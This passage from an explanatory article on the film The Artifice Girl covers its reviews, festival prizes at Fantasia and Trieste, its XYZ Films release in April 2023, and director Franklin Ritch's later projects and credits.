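Jacob Oller was much less impressed. In Paste's *AI Sci-Fi The Artifice Girl‘s Compelling Premise Hides Buggy Source Code*, he complained that Ritch has his characters describe what it is like to think about big issues instead of getting the audience to think about them. By the end, he wrote, the film can feel "less like drama and more like PowerPoint". He called the final act terrible and thought Ritch had wasted Cherry's new body by having her sit and talk. Film Daze's *Fantasia 2022 ‘The Artifice Girl’ Review* also says the film falls short of its premise.

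Both of these reviewers admired the opening, in which the ethics come up as the characters work on a practical problem. Oller has a point about the later scenes, because Ritch wanted every school of thought in the dialogue, and a writer who tries that will end up with some speeches. But Oller was wrong to accuse the film of "voicing every possible point of post-viewing conversation". Nobody on screen explains how Cherry came to have a body she had refused, or what becomes of the other units after Gareth installs the patch.

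## How was the film released, and what has he done since?

*The Artifice Girl* went on general release nine months after its first festival screening. It premiered on 23 July 2022 at the Fantasia International Film Festival in Montreal, a summer festival of horror, science fiction and other genre films. The In The Seats podcast episode *A Few Minutes From Fantasia 2022 With Franklin Ritch* (2022), posted the next day, calls Fantasia arguably the leading festival of its kind in the world. Ritch was delighted to be there. He told Kermode he was "a bit of a dork" and said it was insane that *Shin Ultraman*, a new film about a Japanese superhero, was scheduled for the day before his own.

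### Festival prizes

According to ScreenAnarchy, Fantasia put the film in its Cheval Noir competition, against titles including *The Elderly*, *Polaris* and *Next Sohee*. On 3 August the film won the gold audience award for best international feature, the prize mentioned in Ritch's biography. Some later notices, including the introduction to Starburst's interview, left out the word "audience", making it sound as if a jury had chosen the film.

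Later in 2022, a jury at Italy's Trieste Science+Fiction Festival gave the film the Asteroide Award, which goes to the best science fiction, horror or fantasy film in an international competition for emerging directors. Ritch's biography calls this the top prize "in Trieste", and some summaries mistakenly name the Trieste Film Festival, which is a different event. The award is open to a director's first, second or third work, so Ritch was eligible whether or not *Teardrop Goodbye* counts as a feature.

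The three jurors included Neil Marshall, the British director of *The Descent*. They called the story intelligent and the acting brilliant, and thought the film showed "a beneficial use of technology". That is more optimistic than Ritch's usual description, although it fits the arrests that Cherry makes possible. The festival's artistic director, Alan Jones, praised the "stunning script". Trieste's audience award went to *Mad Heidi*.

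The film premiered in the US on 11 March 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a large film, music and technology festival in Austin, Texas, the city where Ritch had shown *Bedridden* in 2018. Botelho (2023), in *XYZ Films Sci-fi Film 'The Artifice Girl' Set to Release in April*, reported that SXSW nominated the film for its Adam Yauch Hörnblowér Award. Starburst still called the film a nominee shortly before its release in April, so it evidently didn't win.

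The film kept playing at festivals after it went on sale. In July 2023 it had its Asian premiere at the Bucheon International Fantastic Film Festival, a genre festival near Seoul, where it reportedly won a jury award and an audience award. VIMooZ, a film news site, lists it among the 114 official selections of the 2023 Jacksonville Film Festival, which had shown *Teardrop Goodbye* four years earlier.

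The film won awards from both juries and audiences, in at least three countries if the Bucheon reports are right. The audience awards are more surprising because the film consists almost entirely of conversation. But genre festival audiences are unusually willing to sit through 93 minutes of argument about an AI, so their votes don't show how a general audience would respond.

### XYZ Films and the release date

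On 14 March 2023, three days after the SXSW premiere, the genre film producer and distributor XYZ Films announced that it had acquired the film's North American rights. BroadwayWorld's *THE ARTIFICE GIRL Starring Lance Henriksen Lands Acquisition* (2023) carries the press release, which names the negotiators on both sides but gives no price. Another copy of the release, *LANCE HENRIKSEN-STARRER “THE ARTIFICE GIRL” LANDS ACQUISITION* (2023), announces an "immediate theatrical and digital release this spring".

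The two sides may have agreed the deal before it was announced on 14 March. According to the 2022 version of Ritch's Prime Video biography, the film would "make its public debut in the spring of 2023", so somebody had probably planned a spring release before SXSW. Distributors often save their announcements for a festival. The phrase could also refer to SXSW itself, though, so it doesn't establish that the deal was earlier.

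James Emanuel Shapiro, who ran XYZ's American distribution, said the film reminded him of debuts such as *THX 1138*, *Moon*, *Ex Machina* and *Timecrimes*. He was promoting a film his company had just bought, and the comparison was flattering because all four were fairly small science fiction films whose directors went on to larger productions. XYZ also had a good record with films that people mostly watch at home. In its press release, the company counted six number ones on Netflix since the start of the pandemic, and several on the charts for films rented or bought online.

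The film came out in the United States on 27 April 2023, in selected cinemas and on demand. Some later summaries give 1 May, but the evidence from the time is against them. Botelho announced 27 April a month in advance, and McCormack and Starburst both gave it in their interviews. On that day, The Paper Street Podcast (2023), which Ritch's producers run, described the film as "our latest release".

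The later date may be for a separate British release, a few days after the North American one. XYZ had bought only the North American rights, and Microsoft's online store lists the film with a British age rating of 15 and under a different company, The Movie Partnership. This is a guess, though, and Starburst, a British magazine, gave the date as 27 April.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable box-office figure. Cinema takings would be a poor measure of the film's audience anyway, because people could rent it at home from the first day.

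The nine-month wait before its release probably helped the film, because ChatGPT came out in the meantime and gave the public more reason to care about AI.

### Reviews and reputation

Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, scores each film by the percentage of critics who liked it. The Florida Writers Association quoted 94% for *The Artifice Girl* shortly before its release, and News4Jax quoted 93% in April 2023. In May 2023 the score was 92% from 48 reviews, which works out at 44 favourable and four unfavourable. The score shows little about how much critics liked the film, since a critic who mildly liked it counts the same as one who loved it.

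Most of the larger outlets that reviewed the film within about a week of its release liked it. *Variety*, the *Los Angeles Times* and RogerEbert.com all considered the talk a strength, while *The Guardian* gave the film two stars. In December 2023 NPR, the US public radio network, included it in its critics' picks of the year's best films and television. That selection and the Cassavetes Award nomination suggest that critics still remembered the film eight months after it came out, which is unusual for a small film that goes straight to rental.

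Ritch had gained some recognition by then. According to his biography, *Filmmaker*, an American magazine about independent cinema, named him one of its "25 New Faces of Independent Film". The magazine has published this list every year since 1998, and it includes writers, actors and crew as well as directors, as its editor explains in Metrograph's *Filmmaker Magazine Presents*. Ritch was almost certainly on the 2022 list, which Filmmaker Magazine (2022) was promoting on 11 October, less than three months after the Montreal premiere. The biography is publicity, but this claim is unlikely to be invented because the magazine prints the names.

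The list was probably worth more than another festival prize to a director from Jacksonville with one contact in the industry. Producers and agents can use it to find people they haven't heard of, and they can take it as a recommendation of the director himself rather than of a single film.

MovieMaker's reviewer wrote that Netflix or HBO Max "would be wise to snatch up" Ritch for a development deal, in which a company pays a filmmaker to develop new projects for it. The reviewer thought the film built its world better than many productions 100 times its size, and that working far from Los Angeles and New York had given Ritch space to think. The reviewer partly wanted to see him make *Star Wars*-sized films respectable, but was even keener to see what else he could do with "a few excellent actors in a few nondescript rooms".

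No such deal seems to have become public. Ritch told McCormack that people had warned him his life would change when the film came out, and that it had been a crazy year he could never have anticipated.

### Announced plans

Ritch was already talking about other films at the Montreal premiere. He had written a lot during quarantine and told Kermode he had "plenty of scripts and no shortage of stories". He wanted to get away from the tone of *The Artifice Girl*, which he described as a straight drama, and go back to dark comedy. He also wanted to try a political comedy and perhaps a bizarre, subversive horror film, but he gave no titles.

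By the end of 2022 his biography described him as "developing an ambitious follow-up feature film". It again gave no title or subject, so it is unclear whether this was one of the comedies, the horror film or something else. The version News4Jax printed in April 2023 adds several more screenplays and "a rumored TV series". "Rumored" is an odd word in his own publicity, and it may be a joke or a way of mentioning a project he wasn't free to announce.

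That spring, Ritch told McCormack that there were plans for features and possible series on a larger scale, but that he wasn't allowed to discuss them. He said he hadn't been allowed to talk about *The Artifice Girl* for three years, and now that he could, his reaction was "Who cares? I want to talk about the next one." He hoped to bring his Jacksonville colleagues together with more experienced filmmakers, and expected to keep rehearsing over Zoom.

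These remarks are good evidence that Ritch had scripts and was discussing them with somebody, but only weak evidence that any particular film was close to production. Directors with a new release nearly always have several projects in development, and most never get made. Hollywood's writers also went on strike on 2 May 2023, five days after the film came out, and stayed out until late September. That may have delayed any project involving a studio, although Ritch doesn't seem to have blamed the strike in public.

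### Work since 2023

No feature or series directed by Ritch since *The Artifice Girl* has turned up, but one may exist, since a film can spend years in development or editing without a public listing. *The Artifice Girl* itself took about two years to get from first draft to a festival. Shorts are even easier to miss, particularly if he puts them straight on his YouTube channel, Last Resort Ideas.

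Prime Video lists Ritch on two later films, *No Sleep Till* and *The Life of Chuck*, but doesn't specify what he did on either. He most likely acted in them, since other people wrote and directed both and he had acted before.

*No Sleep Till* is the first feature by Alexandra Simpson, a French-born director who spent her childhood summers in Atlantic Beach, on the coast just east of Jacksonville. It follows a few people who stay in the town as a hurricane approaches. Simpson filmed there in 2023 with a mostly non-professional cast, and told Flamingo (*‘No Sleep Till’*, 2025) that she began auditions before she had finished the script. The film premiered on 2 September 2024 in Critics' Week at the Venice Film Festival, where the jury gave it a special mention, and opened in American cinemas on 18 July 2025.

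Ritch plausibly has a part in *No Sleep Till*, a local production that was looking for local people. The part is probably small, since he isn't among the seven performers Rotten Tomatoes lists.

*The Life of Chuck* is a far larger production. Mike Flanagan adapted it from a Stephen King novella, and it stars Tom Hiddleston. It premiered at the Toronto festival four days after *No Sleep Till* played in Venice, and grossed about $21 million after its release in June 2025. Ritch isn't one of the principal actors, and his credit doesn't list a role, so it's unclear what he did on the film.

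The most doubtful credit is *Bryce Howard's: Traders*, in which two women find a mysterious box in their father's garage, switch bodies and discover terrible secrets about each other's lives. A film-recommendation site lists it under Ritch's name, with no date or role. Such sites generally copy from larger databases, where entries for people who share a name sometimes get mixed up. It is also unclear from the title whether Bryce Howard is the actress and director Bryce Dallas Howard.
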